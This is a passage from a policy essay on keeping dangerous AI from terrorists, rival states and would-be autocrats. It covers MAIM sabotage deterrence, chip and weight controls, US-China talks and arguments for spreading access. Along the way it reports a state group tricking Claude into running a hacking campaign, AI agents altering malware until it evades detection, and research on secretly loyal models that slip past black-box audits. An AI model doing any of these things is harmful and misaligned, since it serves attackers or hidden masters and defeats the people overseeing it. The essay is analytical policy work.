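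Later research has not settled how well this works. A review by the research company NSI (2024) describes the literature on deterring terrorism as relatively small and little more than two decades old. *Deterrence, Terrorism, and American Values* argues that deterrence could work on members of terrorist networks, but only if it were so harsh that Americans would rightly refuse to use it. Trager and Zagorcheva recommend more focused punishment, partly because killing bystanders turns moderates into enemies. If deterrence does require such harshness, the case for denial is stronger, because refusing someone access to an AI model requires no brutality.

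Trager and Zagorcheva think denial can work against every type of group. They mostly use the term to mean protecting targets, for example with reinforced cockpit doors and fortified embassies, and refusing to make concessions. Al-Qaida attacked the US embassies in Kenya and Tanzania in 1998 partly because it thought American targets in Africa were easier to hit. So Trager and Zagorcheva's evidence supports resilience at least as much as it supports withholding AI models.

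### Threatening a rival's AI project

Hendrycks and colleagues fear that one great power might be the first to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and then either use it to dominate the others or lose control of it. They propose a deterrent called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, in which each power threatens to sabotage any rival project that seems close to building superintelligence. The clearest trigger would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely by themselves. Other states would then disrupt the project, starting with milder measures and escalating if it continued. A state that expected this sabotage would have less reason to start such a project.

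Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) requires the holders of dangerous AI to be few, visible and rational. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that rivals can find and threaten a frontier project because its data centres cost billions of dollars and give off too much heat to hide easily underground. Five powers watching one another form ten pairs, but fifty holders would form 1,225. A terrorist group running a copied model on rented computers has no data centre worth threatening, and might not care about losing the computers it rents. Successful nonproliferation would therefore help MAIM by keeping the number of holders small.

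The doctrine is also narrower than its name suggests. It aims to stop states from building superintelligence, but does nothing to stop them from using the hacking or biological capabilities they already have. Deterring that use still depends on the older threat of retaliation.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a formal model to show why an AI race differs from a nuclear standoff. In the nuclear case, suppose that a state considering a first strike has a chance π of destroying its rival's weapons before they can be used. Success brings a prize worth V, failure brings a nuclear war that costs D, and the attempt itself costs I. Waiting is worth roughly zero, since both sides survive. The strike is worth making only if V is greater than

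V* = (I + (1 − π) × D) / π

With invented values of 1,000 for D and 10 for I, the prize must exceed 1,020 to justify a strike with a 50% chance of success, and 9,100 to justify one with a 10% chance. The better a rival can hit back, the safer it is for both sides to wait. The AI race has no such second strike. If one state builds superintelligence and controls it, that state dominates the other, and if it loses control, both are ruined. Waiting gives no protection, so each has a reason to race.

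Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney made a related criticism of MAIM in April 2025. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford explains that MAIM borrows its logic from mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can destroy the other. He and Delaney doubted that states could retaliate or identify a saboteur reliably enough for the comparison to hold. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM needs neither ability. They argue that states would sabotage a rival's project before it succeeded, as in American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme, and that fear of sabotage could deter a project even if nobody could prove who was responsible.

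A harder objection comes from Iskander Rehman, a political scientist at RAND, and colleagues. A state that halts its AI project loses roughly what it would lose to sabotage, so it may prefer to carry on and hope that sabotage fails. Suppose that success is worth 1,000 units, continuing costs 50 and halting is worth nothing. The state then has a reason to stop only if sabotage has more than a 95% chance of succeeding. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat is useful even if the rival continues, because the rival must spend heavily on protection and its refusal to negotiate reveals its intentions. If protection raised the cost of continuing from 50 to 200, a sabotage chance above 80% would be enough. That makes deterrence easier, but sabotage must still be very likely to succeed when the prize is so large.

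Whether deterrence would work is disputed. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) think it is unclear whether cyberattacks could eliminate a rival's programme. They find it hard to imagine the United States or China striking a nuclear power's data centres over work that looks harmless to most people. But they add that either might take the risk if it could see that the other was about to gain a decisive advantage, as the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962.

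Jason Ross Arnold argued in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* that a state might not see a rival's dangerous AI progress in time. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued that an intelligence recursion might take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months to years, and that inspections and checks on where chips are could give earlier warning. They also think threats can work without a precise threshold, as they do in deterring cyberattacks on the power grid. Rendall and colleagues are less hopeful about measurement, because AI capabilities can't be counted like missiles and two states could disagree about which is ahead.

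Hendrycks and Khoja accept that bad information could lead to attacks, but they attribute this danger to the race itself and present MAIM as a way to make the race more orderly. They suggest that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models. This admission is uncomfortable because it means that the threat of sabotage stabilises relations only among states that can carry it out, and that states left behind by nonproliferation might become more dangerous.

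Critics also doubted in 2025 that governments would take superintelligence seriously enough to threaten anyone over it. That doubt is now harder to defend, at least for the United States. In September 2026, Wilkins's *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* described a report by a former national security adviser from the Obama years, who wants the United States to start preparing drills in response to China's AI development. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that data centres may attract adversaries who want to harm their rivals. A former official's proposal is still far from a threat that the Chinese government would believe. Rendall and colleagues, writing a month after Wilkins, still expected many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They also judge that China does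 not yet seem determined to race to build it. If so, threats of sabotage could help start the race they are meant to restrain.

AI could also weaken ordinary nuclear deterrence. *Superintelligence Strategy* and other works warn that it might help a state find an enemy's submarines or build an impenetrable missile defence. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes how slowly a state can adapt. The US Navy formally began building its first Columbia-class submarine in 2020, expects to finish it in 2031 and plans to use the class until late in the century. If AI greatly accelerated science, a rival could find a weakness long before the navy could redesign the boats. The political scientist James Fearon thinks that countermeasures could defeat such efforts, even if the rival had superintelligence. If he is right, nuclear weapons will deter great powers for longer than Hendrycks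 and colleagues fear, and those powers have less reason to threaten each other's data centres.

### Three ways to withhold a capability

The second half of the strategy uses three kinds of control. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *Statement on the Center for AI Safety’s Superintelligence Strategy paper* lists them as compute security (keeping track of chips), information security (protecting model weights) and AI security (putting safeguards on models).

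Governments would track advanced AI chips by licensing exports, recording who owns each chip and checking that it is where the owner says it is. The chips could help confirm their own location. Tracking mostly affects those who want to train a powerful model or run one on a large scale, so it does more to hold back a pariah state than a terrorist cell, which can use a model through an ordinary account without owning any chips. Those who think restriction only buys time also expect that, as costs fall, untracked chips will be enough for dangerous models.

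Protecting weights means guarding against both hackers and dishonest employees. Safeguards such as filters mainly restrict people who use the model through the developer's own service. Each control covers a different route, so a serious failure in one can defeat the others. Perfectly protected weights do little to keep dangerous knowledge from terrorists if the model answers every question about pathogens, and filters lose their benefit if someone steals or publishes the weights.

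The two halves of the strategy also conflict over how secure an AI company should be. Hendrycks and Khoja say states could sabotage most AI companies partly because their security is lax, and they advise against protecting projects so heavily that rivals see it as an escalation. But lax security also lets criminal gangs steal models. A company could try to keep out gangs while accepting that a major intelligence service might get in, and it could guard its files closely without putting its data centres underground. An intelligence service that got in could still copy the weights as well as damage the project, so there would be another holder of the model even if the sabotage prevented superintelligence.

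### Which technologies should spread

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a technology should spread if it helps defenders more than attackers, and that governments should restrict it if it helps attackers more and the attacks could be catastrophic. They don't want to restrict every technology that criminals or terrorists could use, because many ordinary tools help criminals but the damage is limited and the tools are very useful to people.

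They think AI help with attacks on critical infrastructure should be restricted, because finding a flaw is much faster than repairing it. Suppose an attacker and a power company get the same model on the same day, and both find a serious flaw within an hour. The attacker can use it at once, but the company may have to wait until it can shut down the equipment, or may depend on old software whose maker has gone out of business. Such systems can stay unrepaired for years.

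They make a similar argument about pathogens. A model that helped someone make a new disease might also help scientists design a vaccine, but people would have to test, manufacture and distribute the vaccine while the disease was spreading. Giving both sides the same AI would not give them an equal chance, because the attacker needs to succeed only once while the defenders have to protect whole populations.

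The claim that AI favours attackers is much less certain as a general rule. Rendall and colleagues report it as a warning from some analysts, and cite Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, who argue that in some contests, extra investment by both sides helps attackers at first and defenders later. In software, for example, when both sides can run only a few searches, the attacker often finds a flaw that the defender missed, but with enough searches the defender can find and repair nearly all the flaws. The argument that repairs are slow therefore applies most strongly to old industrial equipment, and least to software that its makers can update within days, such as web browsers. For disease, the time needed to make and deliver a vaccine gives attackers an advantage that more computing would not quickly remove.

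The rule is hard to apply to a whole model because the same model can find flaws in browsers and power stations and answer questions about vaccines and pathogens. A developer can separate these uses on a hosted service but not after releasing the weights, so the rule would forbid release if even one of the model's capabilities were catastrophic and favoured attackers. The rule could later permit release as companies repair old systems and governments prepare for epidemics. Hendrycks and colleagues describe nonproliferation as "not a permanent solution".

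## The case that adversary states are the greater danger

Hendrycks and colleagues assume that rival great powers will have dangerous AI whatever anyone does, and they count on threats to restrain those powers. A second camp thinks this relies too heavily on threats. It would first try to keep adversary states behind by denying them the best chips, guarding model weights from their spies and protecting the American lead, and would worry about terrorists afterwards. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, took this view in June 2026 when he called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). The camp argues that a state could do far more than terrorists with the same model, which can be true even if governments don't want a catastrophe more than terrorists do.

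### What a state adds to a model

A weapons programme needs laboratories, materials, trained staff, a test site and a means of delivery as well as an AI model, and a large state has all of these or can buy them. A state's programme can also continue through ten years of failure under police protection, whereas a terrorist cell must finish before the police find it. States have a similar advantage in hacking. Breaking into a foreign ministry's network may cost little, but making full use of the stolen information takes linguists, analysts and often armed forces that can act on it.

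A model can give a state more uplift in absolute terms even when a small group gains more for its size. A state with a thousand virologists learns little from a model that a novice would find invaluable, which is partly why Righetti studied lone attackers. But suppose, with invented figures, that a model doubles the output of a state's 1,000 specialists and lets two amateurs do the work of 20. The amateurs' output has grown tenfold, yet the state has gained more than fifty times as much extra work.

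The argument for fearing states first is stronger for espionage and war than for a single epidemic. The harm from spying or preparing for war tends to grow with the amount of work done, so the state's gain from AI matters more. Starting an epidemic is more like crossing a threshold, so AI makes less difference to a state that could already do it than to a pair of amateurs who can now do it for the first time.

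In the past, though, states were far ahead in biology too. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then expanded its programme in secret. Ken Alibek, a senior manager who defected in 1992, said the programme employed about 60,000 people at its peak. It could produce anthrax and smallpox by the ton, and it planned to deliver some of its agents by long-range missile. Western governments did not grasp its size until Alibek and an earlier defector described it. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people.

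No non-state group has come close to matching state biological weapons programmes. In 1984 members of a religious commune in Oregon made 751 people ill with salmonella, and nobody died. Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but its biological attacks killed no one. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five Americans, but the FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory. One Soviet accident killed more people than all of these attacks combined. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) cites an assessment by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that non-state groups have often tried biological attacks but had little success because the weapons are so hard to make and use.

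This comparison is better evidence of what states can do than of what they will do. There is no good evidence that the Soviet Union used the weapons it built in those decades in a war. But the Japanese army spread plague and other diseases in China during the Second World War, and historians' estimates of the dead range from tens of thousands to hundreds of thousands. State restraint is common but not guaranteed. The comparison also comes from a time when expertise was scarce, and AI might supply it.

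### How states have used AI in hacking

States' use of AI is best documented in hacking. In September 2025, a group that Anthropic judged with high confidence to be sponsored by the Chinese state tricked Claude into attacking companies and government agencies around the world. People chose the targets and stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each campaign. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the operation as the first documented large cyberattack with so little human involvement. Claude also made mistakes, such as inventing login details and presenting public information as secret.

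By the following May, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) was describing attackers' use of AI as "industrial-scale". Scoop's *Google Threat Report Warns AI-Driven Cyber Operations Are Scaling* noted that groups linked to China and North Korea were especially interested in using AI to find software flaws.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a more thorough operation. Anthropic's attribution fits public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, which the American and British governments tie to Russia's foreign intelligence service. AI agents checked whether security products had detected the group's malware and, when they had, altered it until it escaped detection again. The human operators mostly adjusted the agents' instructions. Much of the theft concerned Ukraine and its drones. The group copied whole mailboxes from at least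 two makers of drone parts and spent several days reverse-engineering the software of a drone's vision system.

In October 2026 two China-linked groups, Storm-0940 and Vapor Panda, used ARTEX, a free AI tool for testing a network's defences, released in July. *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports Microsoft's findings on Storm-0940. *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (Zorz, 2026) covers findings on Vapor Panda from CrowdStrike, a security company. In November Google reported what it believes is the first attack that AI ran from start to finish, according to *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026).

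| Attackers | Targets | What the AI did | Known results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese state-sponsored group, September 2025 (Anthropic) | About 30, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical makers and government agencies | 80–90% of the work | Break-ins at a small number |
| Russian-linked group, disclosed September 2026 (Anthropic) | More than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe | Most of the routine work, from building tools to sorting stolen data | Mail from at least eight organisations; over 300,000 identity records from a North African government body |
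| Storm-0940, disclosed October 2026 (The Hacker News) | Over 2,250 cloud tenants, the separate areas that organisations rent on a cloud service | Tried to sign in, and took over a software supplier's identities to reach its customers | In several attacks, high-level access in under three hours |
| Vapor Panda, October 2026 (Zorz) | Over 200 organisations in at least 14 countries, including foreign ministries and US defence companies | Planned and ran the intrusions, with a person stepping in at decision points | Nine confirmed intrusions in 11 days |
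| Russian-speaking hackers, reported November 2026 (Otto) | French media, entertainment and education websites | The whole attack, by Google's account | Some victims' data; Google named no state |

Attackers are reaching more targets, but it is less clear that they are succeeding more. The Chinese group of 2025 attacked about thirty targets, and a year later Vapor Panda attacked more than 200 in 11 days. CrowdStrike confirmed intrusions at fewer than one in twenty of Vapor Panda's targets, though others may have gone unnoticed. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) judges that such tools make familiar attacks faster and more numerous without changing the methods. The Hacker News reports that CISA has responded to incidents at federal agencies and critical infrastructure organisations, but CISA gives no count and doesn't separate attempts from break-ins.

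Nearly all of this is spying, and none of the state operations in the table shut down a power station or a hospital. The operations are stronger evidence that states are capable and active than that states are about to cause a catastrophe. Someone who thinks states are the greater danger could answer that a spy who gets into a power company's network in peacetime can do damage there in a war.

AI seems to be eroding the advantage in skilled labour that made states the strongest hackers, which is more awkward for this camp. Anthropic found that a politically motivated hacker and several criminals had run campaigns against many victims that until recently would have needed a team of specialists. It no longer treats an attack's sophistication as a sign that a state is behind it. *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026) reports a similar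 warning. The most automated attack in the table may not be the work of a state. States keep more of their lead in using what they steal, such as drone designs and diplomatic mail, than in stealing it.

These cases also give mixed evidence on whether denying adversaries American models would help. Vapor Panda ran ARTEX mostly on DeepSeek, a Chinese model, so stricter controls on Claude would not have stopped it. Whether Chinese developers reached that level by copying American models is a separate dispute. But Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, in the eight months it reviewed. State hackers were apparently using weaker models, and the policy is meant to keep the strongest ones out of their reach.

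The recorded cases mostly involve certain countries. *AI hacking tool used in US aerospace sector intrusion, Google says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes North Korean hackers posing as recruiters, and The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) mentions cases tied to Iran and Yemen. But American companies published most of these findings, and they have little reason to expose American or allied spying, so the evidence can't show which states use AI for espionage most.

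### When an ally holds the model

An ally can have the same laboratories and armed forces as an adversary of its size. It is safer because it has similar aims, but its government can change in a week. The United States delivered 79 F-14 fighters to Iran in the 1970s, and after the revolution of 1979 they belonged to a hostile state. Iran had trouble getting American spare parts for the jets, but a state with a copy of a model's weights would not need spare parts to keep using it.

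Allies can also lose secrets. Klaus Fuchs came to Los Alamos with the British team that helped build the first atomic bomb, and he passed the bomb's design to the Soviet Union. In the 1970s the engineer A. Q. Khan took Dutch designs for enriching uranium home to Pakistan, and his network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Allies also spy on each other. Jonathan Pollard, a US Navy analyst, was passing secrets to Israel before the FBI arrested him in 1985.

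Each ally with its own copy is another place from which the model can leak. If five allies each had a 2% chance a year (another invented figure) of losing control of their copy, the chance that at least one would do so in a given year would be nearly 10%. Much of this danger disappears if the ally uses the model through the developer's service. The developer can then cut off a new and hostile government, and there is no copy abroad to steal or resell. But the ally then depends on a foreign company that could cut it off over a trade quarrel.

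Refusing to share may not limit the number of holders either. In 1946 Congress ended nuclear cooperation with Britain. The British built their own bomb and tested it in 1952, and the two countries resumed cooperation in 1958. An ally with enough money and talent could likewise build its own AI, or buy it from a rival.

American policy since 2025 has moved between these considerations. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that gave companies from 18 allied and partner countries almost free access to advanced chips, limited access for most other countries, and for the first time controlled exports of the weights of the most powerful closed models. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for exporting complete packages of American chips, models and software to allies, arguing that allies would otherwise turn to rivals. That November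 the administration approved the sale of up to 70,000 advanced chips to two companies in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, on condition that they met security and reporting requirements. These conditions matter a good deal because both countries are American partners that also do business with China.

Chips and ordinary commercial models are much easier to give to allies than a frontier model without its safeguards. Sharing of such frontier models has been narrower, as when the UK tested the Astra models without their cyber safeguards. This testing lets an ally learn what it must defend against, while a country that gets only the public version has to rely on the developer's account of what the model can do.

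### Sponsors, proxies and weak states

Some of the most dangerous holders would be a state and a non-state group acting together. In 2017 US prosecutors accused two officers of Russia's FSB security service of using criminal hackers to break into Yahoo and steal data on 500 million accounts. The state got intelligence, and one of the hackers used the access to make money. Counting such a partnership as only a state or only a non-state group would miss part of the danger.

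States arm groups as well as hiring them. Kempkey and colleagues cite Libya, which supplied weapons to the IRA, and more recently Ukraine, which reportedly sent about 150 drones and 20 experienced operators to the Syrian rebel group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham. The same reports judged that Ukraine's aid played only a modest part. Groups also learn in wars without a sponsor. Members of Latin American drug cartels reportedly joined Ukraine's foreign legion to train with drones. Cartel drone attacks in Mexico had already risen from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022, so this training can't explain the increase.

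People can learn things from this experience that they can't easily learn from a downloaded model, such as how to use a weapon while someone is trying to stop them. Kempkey and colleagues think these routes probably already make terrorist attacks more likely to succeed. But so far they have seen only human skills spread this way, not AI capabilities. They are least sure about a third possibility, that AI could help a state run armed groups abroad without long preparation. Iran spent four decades building its network of allied militias, and AI might do some of the routine planning and communication that such a network needs.

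Other governments shelter groups because they can't expel them. Kempkey and colleagues cite Global Terrorism Index figures that put about nine in ten terrorist attacks, and 98% of deaths from terrorism, in countries in conflict. They also cite a study of 197 countries between 1973 and 2003 in which failing states were more likely to host groups that attacked abroad. Terrorism also weakens states, which may explain part of the correlation.

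Nuclear terrorism supports the case for giving priority to states. The US National Academies concluded that terrorists could carry out a nuclear attack only if a state helped them, lost control of its materials or collapsed, so a government that prevented all three in every state would also prevent nuclear terrorism. AI is different because a group can download an open-weight model without any state's help or failure. However, the group often needs laboratories and dangerous materials as well, and may still depend on a state's help or failure to get them.

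Kempkey and colleagues also question ranking wars between great powers far above every other conflict. They think smaller wars are likely to make great-power war more probable, for example if rival patrons back opposite sides in a war between India and Pakistan. No proxy war of the Cold War became a direct war between the superpowers. They credit this partly to communication between the two sides, red lines that both understood, and having hours to make decisions. AI could shorten that time. They estimate the direction of these effects but not their size. Even so, a non-state group with modest weapons could do enormous harm by drawing states into a war, so the dangers from states and from terrorists partly overlap.

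### Whether rivals can cooperate against terrorists

If a terrorist group could start a war between great powers, those powers have a common reason to keep dangerous models from it. Chan makes this argument, the main reply to the state-first camp, in the Brookings essays, which grew out of a dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University have held since 2019. Most of the best models and the largest computing clusters are in the United States and China, and both have infrastructure that terrorists could attack. Besides an emergency line, Chan proposes common rules on what models may help with and an exchange of information about people who have tried to misuse them. The two countries have shared information about terrorism, cybercrime and drugs before, to a limited degree.

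The Chinese contributors agree about the danger but have reservations about the remedy. Qi Haotian wants cooperation to begin with small steps on specific problems, such as attacks on hospitals or banks, without requiring agreement on political values. Qi also opposes broad limits on the spread of AI, which could hold back poorer countries, and would rather help those countries police misuse themselves. Zheng Lefeng thinks a deal between two governments can't be enough when AI is so cheap, easy to copy and commercial. Zheng credits the nuclear regime with keeping weapons from terrorists by controlling materials, making each government responsible for its own companies and citizens, and establishing that nuclear terrorism is unacceptable. AI has no close equivalent to the controls on materials. Zheng would therefore concentrate on preventing the most catastrophic uses and take any understanding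 between Washington and Beijing to the United Nations.

Zheng wants to restrict terrorists and criminals without either country restraining the other's AI development. This aim separates the Chinese essays from the American camp that fears China most. Tracking chips and guarding weights would help keep models from terrorists, but Beijing has good reason to see the same measures as aimed at China.

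Michael O'Hanlon, an American contributor, also doubts the plan, because inspectors can find a missile silo much more easily than a dangerous computer program or a small biology laboratory. He expects cooperation to work only if the major powers share a purpose and don't turn the technology on each other. The hacking cases show how hard that is. Vapor Panda's campaign took place in October 2026, between two meetings of the American and Chinese presidents. If American companies told Beijing how they catch people misusing their models, Chinese state hackers could use that information to avoid detection. Exchanging the names of suspected terrorists would be safer.

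The US and Chinese governments began with the narrow aim of keeping "non-state bad actors" from exploiting the most powerful models. Bessent announced a protocol for this at the Beijing summit in May 2026 (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). He added that keeping the American lead was "of utmost importance" and that the lead was why China wanted to talk. Days later, China's foreign ministry confirmed only that there would be an intergovernmental dialogue (Brookings, 2026, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*). Semafor found politicians in both American parties split, with some open to a channel with China and others expecting it to backfire. The Institute for Security and Technology was more hopeful in *Ahead of Beijing*, after its staff visited Shanghai and Beijing in April.

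In September the governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue and open a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) points out that nobody had explained which incidents would call for using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. The stated subject had also widened. Both governments' announcements describe an exchange of views on "risks and benefits", and their passages about AI do not mention terrorists (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Before the next summit, Bessent said the two sides also expected to compare ways of testing advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

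The November summit in Shenzhen did not publicly return to the original aim. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports an understanding about military AI. China's account, in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for coordination on AI security risks and for AI to stay under human control. It mentions joint work against online fraud but not terrorists' use of AI. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) suggests that the wider agreement Zheng wants is further off. New American restrictions on AI chips were also testing the truce, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026). In seven months the talks produced a channel and further meetings, but no published rule to keep AI models from terrorists.

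Rival states have achieved more than this in controlling older weapons. In April 2004, two months after A. Q. Khan confessed to selling nuclear technology, the UN Security Council, including China, Russia and the United States, unanimously passed Resolution 1540. It requires every member state, including those that had never joined the relevant treaties, to refuse help to non-state actors seeking nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to make such efforts a crime, and to control the materials. Nearly all members have since reported on their laws, and many have passed new ones. But the committee that oversees the resolution can't punish a state that does nothing, and controls on biological materials still have wide gaps. A similar resolution on AI would have the same weakness, and one permissive country could do more to undermine it, since a model is easier to copy and send abroad than uranium.

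The Nunn-Lugar programme, named after the two US senators who proposed it in 1991, went further because it paid for work that people could see and count. As the Soviet Union collapsed, American officials feared that unpaid guards and scientists would sell weapons or skills. American money and engineers helped deactivate about 7,600 nuclear warheads and destroy some 900 long-range missiles. The programme also helped Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus give up the nuclear weapons on their territory, and dismantled a Soviet anthrax factory in Kazakhstan.

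Russia accepted this help when it was poor and its relations with Washington were good. China is not poor and does not need American guards, so Washington has much less to offer it. Russia let the main agreement lapse in 2013 and ended most of the remaining work on nuclear security in 2014, after it annexed Crimea. The programme had already destroyed missiles by then, but an agreement to exchange warnings about AI would leave much less behind if relations broke down in the same way.

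## The case for spreading access among several parties

Deterring rival states or keeping them behind would leave the strongest models with a few companies and the government that oversees them. A third camp thinks this arrangement is itself the danger, because if one party had AI far better than anyone else's, nobody could check what it did, and it might come to dominate its own country or the world. This camp wants several parties to hold dangerous capabilities, though its members disagree about how many and which ones.

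### How a sole holder could seize power

The fullest account of the danger is *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025). It concerns AI that outperforms the best human experts at designing weapons, hacking, planning and persuading, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. The people best placed to misuse such AI would be heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies. Davidson and colleagues argue mainly that these people would have the opportunity to seize power, and don't estimate how many would want to.

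Rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders. A general planning a coup needs soldiers who will follow, and a president who breaks the law needs officials who will go along with it. In 1973 President Nixon told his attorney general to fire the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general resigned, and so did his deputy. The next official in line obeyed, but the public outcry helped end Nixon's presidency. An AI system trained to obey one person would follow such an order, and copies of it could replace any officials who resigned. Strikes would no longer work either, because AI could replace the strikers.

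Davidson and colleagues expect strong pressure for military and government AI to follow the law, but they describe how this could still go wrong. In one scenario, a country under threat hurries to buy robot soldiers and trains them to obey both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first when the two conflict. In another, the managers of an AI company reject ethical limits on the AI systems that replace their engineers, because the limits would slow the work. Those systems are required only to obey the law, so they will carry out unethical orders that are legal. Even careful rules would leave hard cases, such as a crisis in which the courts and the president disagree about what is legal.

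A leader who could not get openly loyal AI might try to get secretly loyal AI, which would appear to serve the army or a ministry while serving someone else. Davidson and colleagues think the person most likely to arrange this is an executive whose AI systems already do most of the company's research. The executive could order them to build the loyalty into the next generation, which would build it into the one after that, until the army bought a system descended from them. No human engineer would need to know. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports that auditors working from outside caught few of the models deliberately built to be secretly loyal, even when they knew whom the models served, whereas checking the training data worked well.

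AI with no special loyalty could also help someone seize power if nobody else had comparable AI. Davidson and colleagues estimate that by 2030 the largest AI company could run between a million and ten billion copies, day and night, of a system that matched a human worker. The copies could design weapons or hack into the army's existing robots. The plotters might not need the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept the rest from intervening.

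This kind of exclusive access could come about gradually. As costs rose, fewer companies could afford to stay at the frontier. Once AI did all the research, a short lead could become a long one. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that the first four months after that point would bring as much progress as three years at recent rates. In that case, a company four months behind its rival would effectively be three years behind. Inside the leading company, AI would replace the researchers who now use the best models, and executives could demand unrestricted access for themselves.

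So far the number of leading companies has not clearly shrunk. As of April 2025, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever topped one of the hardest science tests. In July 2026 Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, came close to the best American models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). But a rival that catches up with a developer's released model may still be well behind its unreleased ones.

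*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) reasonably proposes that anyone making such an argument should explain how concentrated influence becomes harmful and why the usual corrections fail. Davidson and colleagues explain the second point better than most, because the mechanism they describe removes the people who would make those corrections. But that mechanism depends on armies and governments handing over far more work to AI than they have so far.

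### What a second holder adds

Davidson and colleagues think one leading project would be much more dangerous than several. A second company with equally good AI could examine the first company's models for hidden loyalties that auditors with weaker AI might miss. An army that bought robots from both companies could have each company's systems monitor the other's, and a fault in one company's systems would not affect every robot. Competition would also give each company a reason to sell its best models instead of keeping them for itself.

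Companies can also refuse a government. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US Department of War use its models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight, although it had a contract worth up to $200 million. PC Gamer reported that more than 300 employees of Google and OpenAI signed a letter urging their own leaders to keep refusing too. Their support mattered because a government needs only one willing supplier. If four out of five companies refuse, the fifth company's choice determines the outcome, as the most optimistic party's does in the unilateralist's curse. So although adding companies makes it harder for any one of them to seize power, it may also make it easier for a government to find a willing supplier.

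Davidson and colleagues would share different capabilities with different people. AI that gives strategic advice could usually go to the public, and otherwise to all political parties, auditors and foreign governments. Hacking tools would go first to people securing critical systems, and several parties would monitor those people in case any of them exploited a flaw instead of repairing it. Employees and auditors would get AI that does AI research, so that they could look for hidden loyalties in AI systems. Military AI would stay inside government, with several bodies overseeing it. Davidson and colleagues strongly oppose giving one party access that nobody else has. They also warn that withholding a capability from everyone is safe only if no executive can override the restriction.

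### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, is as interested in which technologies people develop as in who gets them. *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025) argues for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration", which means speeding up technology in general but favouring whatever helps people protect themselves over whatever helps them do harm. He also favours technologies that spread power over those that let a small elite decide for everyone what is right. He contrasts his model of defence, democratic Switzerland, with medieval castles, which protected the people inside but left them dependent on the lord who owned the castle.

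Buterin's examples of defensive technology include open-source vaccines, cleaner indoor air and Community Notes, which lets users of the social network X add corrections to posts. Cleaner air makes it harder for a disease to spread, whoever released it, and gives nobody power over anyone else. Because such tools don't make their holders dangerous, defensive acceleration is a strong argument for sharing them, but a weaker one for releasing a general-purpose model that can also help attackers.

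Besides sharing access, Buterin makes two proposals for AI safety, according to Coinlive's summary of the post. He would make those who use, deploy or build AI legally liable for it, and he would create a way to impose a worldwide "soft pause" on industrial-scale computing hardware. The pause is awkward for a decentralisation programme, because someone would need the authority to impose it.

### The argument for open weights

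After Kimi K3 appeared, some US officials reportedly wanted to ban American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. The industry responded with Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which more than 270 companies and organisations had signed by early August, including Nvidia, Meta, Google and OpenAI. Much of the letter is about cheaper AI and customers' freedom to change suppliers, but the signatories also make a case based on safety.

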